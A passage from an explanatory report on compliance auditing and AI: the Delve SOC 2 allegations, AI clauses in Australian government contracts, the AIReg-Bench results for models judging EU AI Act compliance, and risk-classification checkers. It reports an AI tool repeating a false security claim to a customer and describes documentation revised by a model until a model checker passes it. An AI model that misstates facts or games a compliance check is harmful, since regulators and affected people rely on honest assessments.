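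The supplier panel through which DEWR hired Deloitte now has AI clauses in its standard forms. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) tells agencies to specify whether a consultant may use AI. If AI is allowed, the consultant must describe its proposed use when quoting for the work. Agencies should also consider that banning AI could make a project slower and more expensive. The guide also recommends paying by milestone, which lets an agency withhold money when a report is poor.

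The guide's section on AI covers permission and disclosure, but not how to check the output. Disclosure at the quoting stage works for planned uses, such as the code analysis Deloitte proposed to its client, but misses unplanned ones. The citations went through a chatbot about six months after the contract began, in what staff apparently regarded as tidying up. To cover such uses, a contract would have to require a second disclosure on delivery that lists every use of AI and names the person who checked the results.

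## The allegations against Delve and the independence of automated audits

Deloitte's review of the welfare software was not an attestation, so the independence rules for attestations did not apply. Those rules are central to a dispute over Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for security audits. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve of mass-producing audit reports, including the auditors' conclusions, for audit firms to sign without checking. Delve denies the accusation. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the dispute.

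Most of the disputed documents are SOC 2 reports, which cover security controls rather than AI specifically. They matter for AI assessments because AI companies buy them to reassure customers. *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* (2025), a press release from Delve's lead investor, Insight Partners, names the AI start-ups Lovable, Bland and Wispr Flow among more than 500 clients. Companies also sell the same kind of compliance software for AI standards.

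### What a SOC 2 report attests

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 for companies that handle other people's data. The company describes its security measures, and an accounting firm examines whether the description is fair and the measures are adequate. A Type I report covers the design of the measures on one date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often several months. Every report covers security, and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

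An auditor examining the company that makes the CV screener might test whether former employees lose access to applicants' files. A clean report would not be evidence that the software scores applicants accurately or treats women fairly.

Only a licensed accounting firm may sign the opinion. American states regulate this through their accountancy laws. The Delaware Code, for example, lists examinations under the AICPA's attestation standards among the services it defines. Unlicensed staff can do much of the testing if a licensed accountant supervises them. The firm must be independent of the company in fact and in appearance, and it must not make decisions that belong to the company's management.

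A company being audited prepares the evidence and wants to pass, and its customers usually cannot see that evidence. They rely on the auditor's opinion because it could have been unfavorable. If somebody writes "no exceptions noted" before the auditor has examined the evidence, and nobody revises it, a secure company and an insecure one will receive the same report.

### What the leaked drafts contain

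In December 2025 an email told several hundred Delve clients that a spreadsheet linking to their draft reports had been open to the public. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed the exposure but called the email's claims about the audits false. Employees of several clients then pooled what they knew, and one of them published the results in *Delve* under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). They analysed 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II, and 81 forms for ISO 27001, another security standard.

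| Part of a SOC 2 report | Who should write it | What DeepDelver alleges about the drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | The auditor | Already written before some clients had described their company |
| Management's assertion | The company, often from the auditor's template | Claims all five areas, though the tests cover only security |
| Description of the system | The company | Nearly all template text, plus a short company profile and diagrams |
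| Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the auditor writes the rest | The same tests and results in all 259 Type II drafts |

The most quoted figure, that 493 of 494 files contain the same sentence about scanning devices, is weaker evidence than it sounds. *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, published by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, described these as 493 "near-identical" reports. The sentence comes from the description of the system, which the audited company is supposed to supply. A company may use a template there and still have a real audit, provided that the text is true and the auditor checks it.

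The test results are more troubling. In all 259 Type II drafts, the same four controls could not be tested, supposedly because no relevant event had occurred. According to the drafts, no client had suffered a security incident, changed its key staff significantly or lost a customer. If each company independently had a 95% chance of keeping its key staff and their roles unchanged, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million (0.95^259). The result for the fourth control, on cyber insurance, was about security incidents and did not mention insurance. All 259 drafts also contained the same grammatical error, "because there no security incidents".

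Other errors suggest that a script filled in the drafts. Someone had typed "sdf" into the spreadsheet as test data, and the letters reappeared in a draft report. Another draft had the cover of one audit firm, Accorian, but the licence number of a different firm, Accorp.

All this concerns drafts, and an auditor could have done the tests and corrected the text afterwards. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports published by clients such as Ziina and Cluely, and found that the only addition was Accorp's digital signature. DeepDelver asserts that the same is true of every other client, but a few comparisons cannot establish that. An unchanged text also does not prove that nobody did any testing, since the draft for a company that passed every test would need no changes. It is harder to see how an auditor who had read the result on insurance could have left it in.

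The auditors' working papers would settle much of this, because they should record what evidence the auditors examined, when, and what they found. The leak contained reports and forms but no working papers.

DeepDelver also has an interest in the outcome, as a dissatisfied client who says their company lost sales over its security claims. DeepDelver admits that the company adopted minutes for a board meeting that never took place. The admission is first-hand evidence of how the product worked, but it also gives DeepDelver a reason to shift the blame. Oliver had not verified the allegations when writing *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, but considered them specific enough to take seriously. A second post on 28 March drew on screenshots and recordings from an alleged whistleblower, according to Development Corporate.

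### Delve's denial

Delve states in its *Response to Misleading Claims* that it does not conduct audits or issue reports. Its software collects information from customers, gives auditors a dashboard to review the evidence, and provides a draft report for the customer to edit. Licensed auditors, it says, then test the controls independently and issue the final report. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network, which the company says consists of established firms that other compliance platforms also use.

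Delve says the reports share wording because its clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on recognised standards. It says that it uses templates provided by auditors and does not dictate the final reports. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates too, which customers are responsible for reviewing and changing.

Much of this is plausible. Companies following the same standard need similar controls, and an auditor would test them in similar ways. If Accorp supplied the template, that would explain why its licence number was already in the drafts. DeepDelver also found a report on Lovable, by the audit firm Prescient, in which the tests and conclusions seemed specific to the company. So at least one auditor working with Delve's material apparently wrote its own tests and conclusions.

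But standardisation explains identical controls and tests much better than it explains identical results. Delve says the customer receives a draft before the auditors test the controls. If the leaked drafts are genuine, their results were therefore placeholders at best. The dispute is then about whether the auditors ever replaced them with real findings, which Delve's response does not address.

Delve has also compared itself to tax preparation software and stressed that it has "never signed an audit report", according to Infinity Compliance. The comparison fits the customer's part of the report, since tax software fills in a return that the taxpayer signs. It does not fit any auditor's conclusions that Delve drafted, because tax software does not draft the tax inspector's finding that the return is correct.

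On 3 April the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" (quoted in The Tech, *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud*, 2026). They alleged that someone had posed as a customer to take internal data. That may be true, and it would matter in a lawsuit over the data, but it is irrelevant to whether the auditors did their tests.

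Delve changed its practices at the same time. It offered all active customers free new audits and promised to remove audit firms "that don't meet our standards", according to TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve*. It also halted all automation that interacted with audit workflows, according to a summary of Kaushik's statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. A company losing customers might take these steps even if the allegations were false, so they do not amount to an admission. But they are somewhat at odds with Delve's earlier description of the network as established, independent firms.

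### Templates sold as AI

In its press release, Insight Partners promised AI agents that would run compliance work in the background. DeepDelver found mostly forms with default answers, including ten standard risks and three imaginary security incidents. DeepDelver also counted 14 integrations that drew data from other software, and said the rest were places to upload screenshots. Delve answers that it supports more than 120 "automated integrations and subservices", which may be a broader category than the one DeepDelver counted.

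If DeepDelver is right, most of the false statements came from fixed text that Delve offered to every client, not from hallucinations. A client might not notice this text in its own report, because it looks odd only when compared with other clients' reports. A language model could make the copying harder to detect by wording each report differently, even if nobody had done any more testing.

The product did include some AI. An assistant chatbot flagged the evidence as insufficient more than half the time, but the author's company passed its audit anyway. Another tool answered about 70% of a prospective customer's security questions. It drew on the company's policies, which described a remote management system for staff laptops that the company did not have, so it repeated a false claim to the prospective customer. The company noticed and said nothing.

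### Platform, auditor and customer

Delve says in its defence that auditors are responsible for the conclusions and customers for the evidence. But customers had paid Delve because they did not know how to do the work themselves. DeepDelver's company worried that its answers would fail an audit, and says Delve reassured it that no client had ever failed one.

The auditor has the clearest duty because it signs the opinion. It must gather enough evidence to support that opinion and cannot simply accept management's assertion, let alone a software supplier's draft. If the auditor signed without testing, Delve having written the draft would not excuse it. A state accountancy board can discipline a licensed firm, much as a court can discipline a lawyer who signs a brief.

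DeepDelver emphasizes the claim that auditors marketed as American worked from India. Misleading customers about this would be wrong, but an auditor's location is poor evidence of an audit's quality. *CertPro CPA LLC*, an entry in the auditor directory of Delve's rival Sprinto, lists a licensed American accounting firm whose physical presence is in India. It matters more whether a licensed accountant supervised the testing.

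It is more useful to ask whether the auditors were independent of Delve. DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months went to Accorp or to Gradient, a firm that certifies companies under ISO 27001. An auditor normally has to be independent of the company it audits, which in these cases was Delve's client rather than Delve. But a firm that gets much of its work from one platform has a reason not to fail that platform's customers. It would be prudent for an auditor to tell readers how much of its income depends on such referrals.

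In the AICPA's peer review system, accountants inspect other firms' work. According to WeMoral, the body in charge of these reviews has asked reviewers to look out for firms whose risk assessments and tests are the same across clients. WeMoral treats the fraud as proven, so its report of this request needs confirmation from the AICPA. The advice would be sensible. Two clients may need the same backup test, but an auditor who records the same risks for a hospital supplier and a video app has probably not considered the particular risks of either.

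Customers keep some of the responsibility, because management signs its own assertion. DeepDelver alleges that every Type II report through Accorp claimed to cover availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, although the tests covered only security. A customer could discover this by reading its own report. The price and the workload were also warning signs. Delve first quoted DeepDelver's company $15,000, then charged $6,000 and included a second certification and a penetration test (a simulated attack). The company spent about four hours on compliance plus two for each employee, and later needed more than 200 hours to do the work properly.

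DeepDelver warns other clients that they remain responsible for what they told their own customers. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also suggests that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable. This seems right, although a small company misled by its supplier deserves more sympathy than one that knew its minutes were invented. The judge in the Kansas patent case likewise held each lawyer responsible for what they had signed, even though the lawyers had relied on one another.

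Delve is not an accounting firm and did not sign the audit reports, so the AICPA's standards do not bind it directly. Its liability would depend mainly on its contracts and on the ordinary law of fraud and misleading advertising. A platform can therefore shape hundreds of audits while others bear the professional duties.

### Customers and lawsuits since March

Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory in early April. The Tech reported that Selin Kocalar, one of Delve's founders, described this as "parting ways". The AI software company LiteLLM stopped using Delve and planned to obtain new certifications through a different supplier and auditor, according to Briefly's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*. LiteLLM's decision followed a malware incident in its own open-source software.

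Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x among the clients that announced moves to rival platforms. However, Infinity Compliance reported that Lovable said it was not a Delve customer. Delve's investor had named Lovable as a client in 2025, so both accounts could be accurate if Lovable had already left.

The lawsuits are less well documented. WeMoral reports that a class action over "sham security audits" names Delve. It was filed in federal court in California on 21 April. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* describes an earlier lawsuit, filed on 1 April against Mercor, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The plaintiff alleges that Mercor failed to maintain basic cybersecurity before a data breach. Captain Compliance blames the breach on Mercor's trust in Delve, but it sells compliance services and treats the alleged fraud as established. A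 complaint gives only one side's allegations, and a breach would not by itself show that an earlier audit was false.

### The same software for AI standards

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including how it assesses risks and assigns responsibility. A certification body examines the organisation and issues a certificate covering its management system. The maker of a CV screener could therefore hold a certificate even if a version of its software ranked applicants unfairly. The certificate does not replace the conformity assessment under the EU AI Act.

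Delve marketed help with ISO 42001, but DeepDelver says its platform did not support the standard and outside consultants did the work by hand. The evidence about generated reports therefore does not extend to AI certificates.

Rivals do offer ISO 42001 on their platforms. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, lists ISO 42001 among the more than 30 frameworks that Thoropass covers, and the CertPro entry in Sprinto's directory lists both SOC 2 and ISO 42001. Thoropass lets customers collect evidence once and reuse it for several certifications. This saves work, but it can also repeat an error. If a security auditor accepts a false record of who can access the training data, that record could also support an AI certificate.

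Thoropass also has its own accounting practice, which performs the SOC 2 audits. It assigns an auditor on the first day, and customers report finishing up to 60% faster. Starting early can help because the auditor can identify missing evidence before the customer wastes months. But there needs to be a firm boundary between the auditors and colleagues who work on a client's controls, because auditors should not test controls that their colleagues chose or operated. The concern is greater when an AI developer supplies the reviewer of its own product, as Anthropic does when its models review its safety reports.

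### What audit regulators expect when auditors use AI

The best-known audit regulators oversee audits of company accounts, not SOC 2 reports, but their approach to AI is a useful comparison. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates audits of listed companies. In 2024 it amended its standards on analysing electronic data with software, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. An auditor who uses software to pick out unusual transactions must investigate them and decide whether they point to an error or a weak control. The auditor must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that the company obtained from outside and passed on. These rules cover data analysis in general, so an auditor using a language model has to work out how they apply.

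The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance includes an example of an AI tool that helps select accounting entries for testing and describes how firms might document such tools, but it adds no new requirements. In a review published with the guidance, the FRC found that the largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm that records only how often staff use a tool cannot tell whether the tool helps them find problems.

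The PCAOB's concern with the source of electronic information would apply equally to a security audit. DeepDelver says that employees uploaded screenshots of their settings as proof that their laptops were secure, and that the screenshots showed neither a username nor a device number. A language model could check thousands of these screenshots in an afternoon and correctly report that every setting was right, but neither the model nor the auditor could identify whose laptops they came from.

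## AIReg-Bench: language models judging compliance with the EU AI Act

A language model cannot tell whose laptop appears in a screenshot, but it may still judge genuine evidence well. AIReg-Bench measures how well language models judge compliance with the EU AI Act. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with reference answers for comparing models. Marino and colleagues released it in October 2025 and revised their paper in February 2026.

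### 120 files for systems that do not exist

Real technical documentation would make the best test, but hardly any is public, so Marino and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, write 120 excerpts about invented high-risk systems. The model first made up a system and a company to sell it. The researchers then gave it one article of the Act and had it suggest "subtle and not blatant" ways the system could breach that article. Finally, it wrote the passage of documentation that such a company might give an assessor, with the breach visible only in the facts described. The researchers steered one third of the excerpts towards compliance instead.

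The excerpts cover eight uses from Annex III of the Act: traffic safety, gas supply, grading students, monitoring exams, hiring, dismissal, credit scoring and dispatching emergency services. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles, on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, or accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. There are three excerpts for each combination of use and article, 120 in total. Fifteen are about hiring software, the category that includes the CV screener.

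Six people with legal training judged the excerpts: two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Each excerpt went to three of them, who scored it from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and wrote a short explanation. They had about 20 minutes per excerpt and could look things up but could not use a language model.

One excerpt describes the SafeRoute Traffic Monitor, which predicts road hazards. Its training data comes mostly from wealthy city centres. Poorer and suburban districts have about 35% of the road network but supply less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there are 17% lower on average. The fictional provider discloses these disparities, says it only partly corrected them, and warns users. The three experts gave SafeRoute 2, 3 and 3 for data governance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a 3, on the grounds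 that the provider had documented the bias thoroughly but had not fixed it.

Ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, including Gemini, did the same task with nearly the same instructions. They received the system description, the text of the article and the excerpt, but could not look anything up. The researchers compared each model's score with the median of the three experts' scores.

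### How closely the models matched the experts

The simplest measure is bias, the average of the model's score minus the experts' median. A positive bias means the model was more lenient. Because errors in opposite directions cancel out, a model can have a bias near zero and still be wrong often. Mean absolute error avoids this by averaging the size of the gaps regardless of direction.

Rank correlation measures whether the model puts the excerpts in the same order as the experts, from least to most compliant. A model that rated every excerpt too high by the same amount would still get a perfect correlation of 1.

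Weighted kappa measures agreement on the scores themselves, after allowing for chance:

κ = 1 − Σ(w × O) / Σ(w × E)

For each possible pair of scores, such as a 4 from the model and a 2 from the experts, O is how often the pair occurred. E is how often it would occur if the model gave the same scores in random order. The weight w is the square of the difference between the two scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0.

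| Model | Weighted kappa | Rank correlation | Bias | Mean absolute error | Scored above the experts | Scored below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.856 | −0.225 | 0.458 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.838 | −0.067 | 0.450 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 0.475 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.842 | +0.458 | 0.558 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
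| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.779 | −0.150 | 0.600 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.810 | +0.492 | 0.592 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.825 | −0.108 | 0.625 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.809 | −0.192 | 0.658 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.757 | +0.258 | 0.692 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.798 | +0.742 | 0.775 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the median expert's score exactly on 72 of the 120 excerpts and came within one point on all but 7. When it was wrong, it was usually too strict. Marino and colleagues name it as the best model on mean absolute error, but GPT-5's error is slightly lower in their own figures. With only 120 excerpts, the difference is probably not meaningful.

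OpenAI's o3 mini was lenient, scoring 65 excerpts higher than the experts did and only 2 lower. GPT-4o was also lenient, but it had the second-highest rank correlation with the experts' scores. It could therefore help a firm decide which files to examine first, although its passes would be unreliable.

The researchers tried to correct GPT-4o's leniency by telling it to be "harsh but fair" instead of "rigorous but fair". Its bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its kappa fell to 0.722 and its mean absolute error rose to 0.642. The rank correlation fell from 0.842 to 0.791, so GPT-4o must have marked down some of the wrong excerpts rather than lowering every score by a similar amount. Removing the text of the article lowered kappa more, to 0.654.

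Extra training on legal material did not make up for a weaker model. The researchers also tested two Saul models, which had this training, and the larger one reached a kappa of 0.596, below all ten general models.

### Newer models and a different test

These were the leading models of 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Nobody appears to have published AIReg-Bench results for a 2026 model. The closest newer evidence concerns knowledge of the law. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?*, Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and several other systems 110 open questions about the AI Act. GPT-5.5 met every marking criterion on 89% of the questions when it had a tool that retrieved relevant passages.

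The evaluation also included five assistants built for this kind of work, and only two consistently beat the general-purpose systems. The weakest satisfied every criterion on 63% of the questions, yet 97% of its answers passed a check for clear and professional language, so a signatory cannot judge an assistant's accuracy by how well its answers are written.

Answering questions about the Act is different from noticing that a file does not comply with it, so these results cannot replace a new run of AIReg-Bench. The reference answers also describe the law as of 1 May 2026, before the Digital Omnibus changed the deadlines.

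Some of the marking is debatable too. One question was whether software that only structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The criterion required a clear no, and answers failed it in 45 of 48 judgements. The published example failed for saying "not necessarily", which is arguably the more careful answer because the Act never exempts a system that profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues concede that the criterion may partly reflect its author's preference.

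### A score of 1 from one expert and 5 from two

AIReg-Bench has the same difficulty with its reference answers. The worst disagreement was over a credit-scoring system's risk management, which three experts scored 1, 5 and 5. The median is 5, so a model that answered 5 would match the reference answer perfectly. A model that answered 1, perhaps for the same reason as the first expert, would be four points out, the largest error the scale allows. The kappa formula weights that error sixteen times as heavily as a one-point error. A provider using the model that answered 5 would be told that its system very probably complied, although a legally trained expert thought this very unlikely.

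Using the median is still reasonable for a benchmark, because it limits the influence of an unusually strict or lenient annotator. This team had one strict annotator, with an average deviation of −0.917, and one lenient annotator, with an average of +0.600. The lone score of 1 may have come from the strict annotator. But a provider answers to an authority or a court, which might read the file as the first expert did. The provider would learn most from that expert's written explanation, which it could check against the software.

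Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among several annotators, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The six experts' alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Leaving out the strictest and most lenient annotators would have raised it to 0.786, but the researchers kept everyone to avoid selecting data after seeing the results.

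Part of the disagreement comes from the law. The disagreement was greatest for data governance and for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The expert who gave SafeRoute a 2 explained that Article 10, on data, has "few brightline requirements", so it was hard to say where a 1 would begin. No court had interpreted these articles, and the technical standards meant to make them concrete were unfinished. Other areas of regulation have this problem. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named the abstractness of regulations.

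Gemini's 0.863 and the experts' 0.651 are different statistics, so they don't show that the model is more reliable than the lawyers. Gemini was also compared with the median of three experts, which is steadier than any one expert's score. Marino and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 60 of the excerpts, leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether the model or that expert came closer to the remaining ones. Gemini did at least as well as the omitted expert 91% of the time and qualified as a substitute for all three experts. GPT-5 and Grok 4 each qualified for two, and the other seven models for none.

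This is good evidence that the best models of 2025 could do this particular task about as well as a person with legal training. However, only two of the six people in the comparison gave AI regulation as their specialty, because the researchers found very few AI Act experts who were willing and able to do the work.

### What the excerpts leave out

The invented providers are unusually honest because the instructions for creating breaches ruled out "lies or missing details". The fault always lay in the system, and the documentation described it. SafeRoute's provider, for example, supplies the figures that count against it. A real provider wants to pass, so its documentation might state that the team had reviewed the training data and found it representative, without giving the share from each district. A model's score on AIReg-Bench is weak evidence of whether the model would notice that omission.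 Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable assessment from a model.

Virgolin and colleagues put some pressure on their systems in one version of their test, in which the user replied to every answer by suggesting that it might contain hallucinations. Most overall scores changed little. A provider arguing for a pass would be more persuasive than this user, because it could offer reasons and new documents.

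All the evidence in the AIReg-Bench excerpts is made up. The researchers told gpt-4.1-mini to invent research and findings where necessary and to keep the numbers realistic. They also asked the experts how credible each excerpt was as technical documentation, and 276 of the 360 ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. That credibility makes the benchmark a better test, but it is worrying for assessors, because a cheap model could already write bias statistics that legally trained readers found credible.

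The test also consists of a single exchange, whereas the compliance professionals whom Marino and colleagues interviewed described long conversations between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An assessor could ask SafeRoute's provider why the suburbs had not shared their data, or have an engineer repeat the bias test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) sets out ways to verify each of the requirements, only one of which is technical documentation.

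Each excerpt deals with one article, so the benchmark doesn't test whether models can detect contradictions between sections of a file, such as those on data and accuracy. Every system was also high-risk by design, so the benchmark doesn't test the earlier step of choosing the risk class.

### A checker that rereads its own suggestions

In *Simplifying software compliance*, Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025) worked from real software, using IBM's public tutorials for two systems, one that approves credit and one that predicts medical costs. They wrote draft documentation by hand from the tutorials, deliberately leaving gaps where the tutorials had no information. They then had language models look for the gaps using 65 questions based on an earlier version of the Act. Each draft lacked about half the required information.

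ChatGPT 3.5 detected almost none of this. For the credit system, it answered 50.77% of the questions correctly, the same score as answering yes to all of them. The draft mentioned no risk management system, but when asked for evidence of one, ChatGPT cited a reliable prediction algorithm and methods for explaining the system's decisions. GPT-4 answered about 70% of the questions correctly. The best tool, DoXpert, answered 82% to 83% correctly. It retrieves the paragraphs most relevant to each question and has GPT-4 answer from those alone. These were 2023 models, so the percentages are out of date.

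Next, the researchers filled the gaps that DoXpert had found and ran it again to confirm that they were gone. The documentation for the credit system grew from 10 pages to 21. For example, DoXpert had found no assessment of human oversight, so the researchers added paragraphs describing several layers of oversight, and the answer changed to yes. But DoXpert checks only the documentation, so that answer could not show that anyone had built those layers into the software.

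Three legal experts reviewed the final versions. DoXpert agreed with the majority of them on 96.9% of the questions for the credit system and 84.6% for the medical one. Because the experts answered yes to most questions, a program that always answered yes would have agreed with the majority on 93.9% and 81.5%, which is only two fewer questions out of 65 for each system.

The same effect explains why the experts' kappas were only 0.15 to 0.46, even though any two of them gave the same answer to between 71% and 88% of the questions. When most answers are yes, high agreement is likely by chance. The experts disagreed mainly about how much detail is enough. For example, the medical system's documentation named "a dedicated team of data scientists" as its developers, and they disagreed on whether that identified the people responsible.

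In this experiment people wrote the additions, but a provider could easily have a model draft the file, score it, and revise it until it passed. Each round would make the text fit the checklist better without changing the software. If the same model wrote and scored the file, it would probably also repeat any misreading of the Act, although different models can share errors too. The first score is more informative than the last because the text has not yet been revised to raise the score.

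A provider can still use this process to find gaps, as long as somebody verifies every added statement. If the CV screener has no control that lets a recruiter set a score aside, somebody has to build one before anyone describes it.

### What a score is worth to a signatory

Suppose a model gives the CV screener's section on human oversight a 2 when it deserves a 4. An engineer spends an afternoon rechecking the controls and finds that they work, and somebody rewrites the section. If the model instead gives a 4 to a section that deserves a 2, nobody has a reason to look again. The signatory declares conformity, and under internal control no outside body checks the file before the product goes on sale. Errors towards "compliant" are therefore much less likely to be found, and they are the ones that lead someone to sign a false declaration. False alarms also do harm, since people who see too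 many may start to ignore them.

A full assessment covers several requirements, and the model could score any of them too high. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% of the excerpts above the experts' median. If each of five sections independently had a 10% chance of an inflated score, about 41% of files would contain at least one (1 − 0.9^5). At o3 mini's higher rate, 98% of files would.

Many of those scores would be harmless, since a file given a 2 instead of a 1 still fails. The dangerous errors turn a fail into a pass. Marino and colleagues count 4 and 5 as compliant when they calculate each model's F1 score, a measure of how accurately it identifies compliant files. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.913, and o3 mini lowest, at 0.736. But F1 combines false passes and false alarms in one number. The dataset is public, so a firm could count the false passes separately before choosing a model.

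A good score can help a signatory show that the choice of model was reasonable, but it is less useful for defending a particular finding. Under the ABA committee's opinion, even a well-tested tool cannot replace a lawyer's professional judgement. Deciding whether recruiters have enough control over the CV screener requires that kind of judgement. Marino and colleagues call their benchmark a starting point, not proof that models are ready for legal practice.

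The score also applies only to the model version and instructions tested, as GPT-4o's results with different prompts show. A firm should run its own test on past files whose faults it knows. In some of these files, it should remove a bias test or add an invented one, since AIReg-Bench contains neither kind of file. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

Published results can also count against a signatory. A provider that relied on o3 mini's passes after October 2025 would have to explain why it chose a model known to be lenient. An authority would also want to know why someone signed if the records showed that the model had given the oversight section a 2. "The model was wrong" may be a good answer, provided someone tested the control at the time and recorded what they found.

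## Automated risk classification: public AI Act checkers and Meta's product reviews

AIReg-Bench left out risk classification, which a provider has to settle first. More depends on it than on any later score. If a model wrongly passes the CV screener's section on human oversight, the rest of the file still exists and someone may later read it, but if the model wrongly classifies the screener as not high-risk, the provider compiles no file and signs no declaration of conformity.

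Classifying a system's risk as too high wastes money, but people tend to notice the mistake because somebody has to approve the budget for the assessment. Few managers will question a classification that saves them that expense.

### An exemption that providers grant themselves

Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts some systems whose use appears in Annex III. The system must not pose a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

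| Condition in Article 6(3) | A possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Converting CVs into one file format |
| It improves the result of work a person has already completed | Correcting the grammar of a recruiter's interview notes |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review | Pointing out that a recruiter has scored one group of applicants unusually low |
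| It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing CVs so that recruiters can search them |

A system that profiles people remains high-risk whichever condition it meets.

A product description may not show whether software materially influences a decision. Suppose a search tool returns 400 CVs and recruiters open only the first 20. The sort order then largely determines who is considered, even if the provider calls it a convenience. A language model given only the description would have no information about which CVs recruiters open.

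Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and give it to an authority on request. The article does not require a named person to sign the document. The 2024 text also required the provider to register the system in an EU database, stating the condition it relied on and briefly summarizing its reasons. Registration matters because an authority will not request documentation for a product it does not know about. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus. Many summaries describe the original Act or the proposal, so a provider should check the amended text of Articles 6 and 49.

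Article 80 of the 2024 text distinguishes between honest and deliberate errors. An authority that finds an exempted system to be high-risk orders the provider to bring it into compliance by a deadline. The provider faces a fine if it fails to comply, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements. A provider misled by a model would therefore normally get a chance to correct the mistake before being fined. It would need records to show that the mistake was honest, which would be difficult if it had asked a chatbot five times and kept only the one favourable answer.

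### Twelve public checkers

A small firm without a lawyer may well begin with a free online AI Act checker. Tao and colleagues found 45 of them in September 2025 and selected 12 to study, including one from the European Commission. The most visited had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

Only two of the 12 tools use AI. One is a custom version of ChatGPT, and the other looks like a chatbot but follows a largely fixed script. Eight are questionnaires that apply fixed rules to the user's answers. The remaining two analyse technical material, such as a model's documentation or test results.

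The researchers ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires and collected the 48 reports. The cases included a CV screener, a workplace emotion reader and a model used only for research. Because the reports came from fixed rules, they are evidence about automated checking in general but weak evidence about language models.

All eight questionnaires gave a risk level and a list of duties, but only four told users what role they had under the Act. An employer that bought the CV screener could wrongly believe it had to write technical documentation for software whose code it had never seen. The company that built the software could mistakenly prepare only for a deployer's duties.

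The reports were also vague. Tao and colleagues used a list of 213 hedging expressions to identify uncertain or conditional sentences, which made up 65% of sentences on average. In two collections of annotated text used to develop such methods, the rates ranged from 13% to 23%. The comparison is rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because a compliance report has a different purpose from a scientific article. The most heavily hedged reports, from Statworx, averaged only 3.3 sentences, so one hedged sentence greatly changes the percentage.

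Some hedging is also correct, because a duty can depend on a fact that the checker does not have. A more useful criticism is that the reports did not separate missing facts from real conditions in the law. A provider cannot act on "You may be high-risk," but "You are high-risk if the software evaluates applicants' personal data to predict their performance" identifies a fact that an engineer can establish.

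Of 220 sentences containing words such as "must" or "should", 168 (76%) did not give the user a practical instruction. That share falls to 15% if statements of legal duties, including the duty on AI literacy, count as instructions. The checkers usually named the duties but rarely explained how to fulfil them, which may be all that users should expect from a tool advertised as a risk classifier.

Ten of the 12 checkers covered both banned practices and high-risk classification. Only four or five covered each of the requirements for high-risk systems, such as data governance and human oversight. Only three mentioned registration, so a provider correctly told that it was exempt could still have missed the duty to register that came with the exemption under the 2024 text.

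### Wrong answers from fixed rules and from a chatbot

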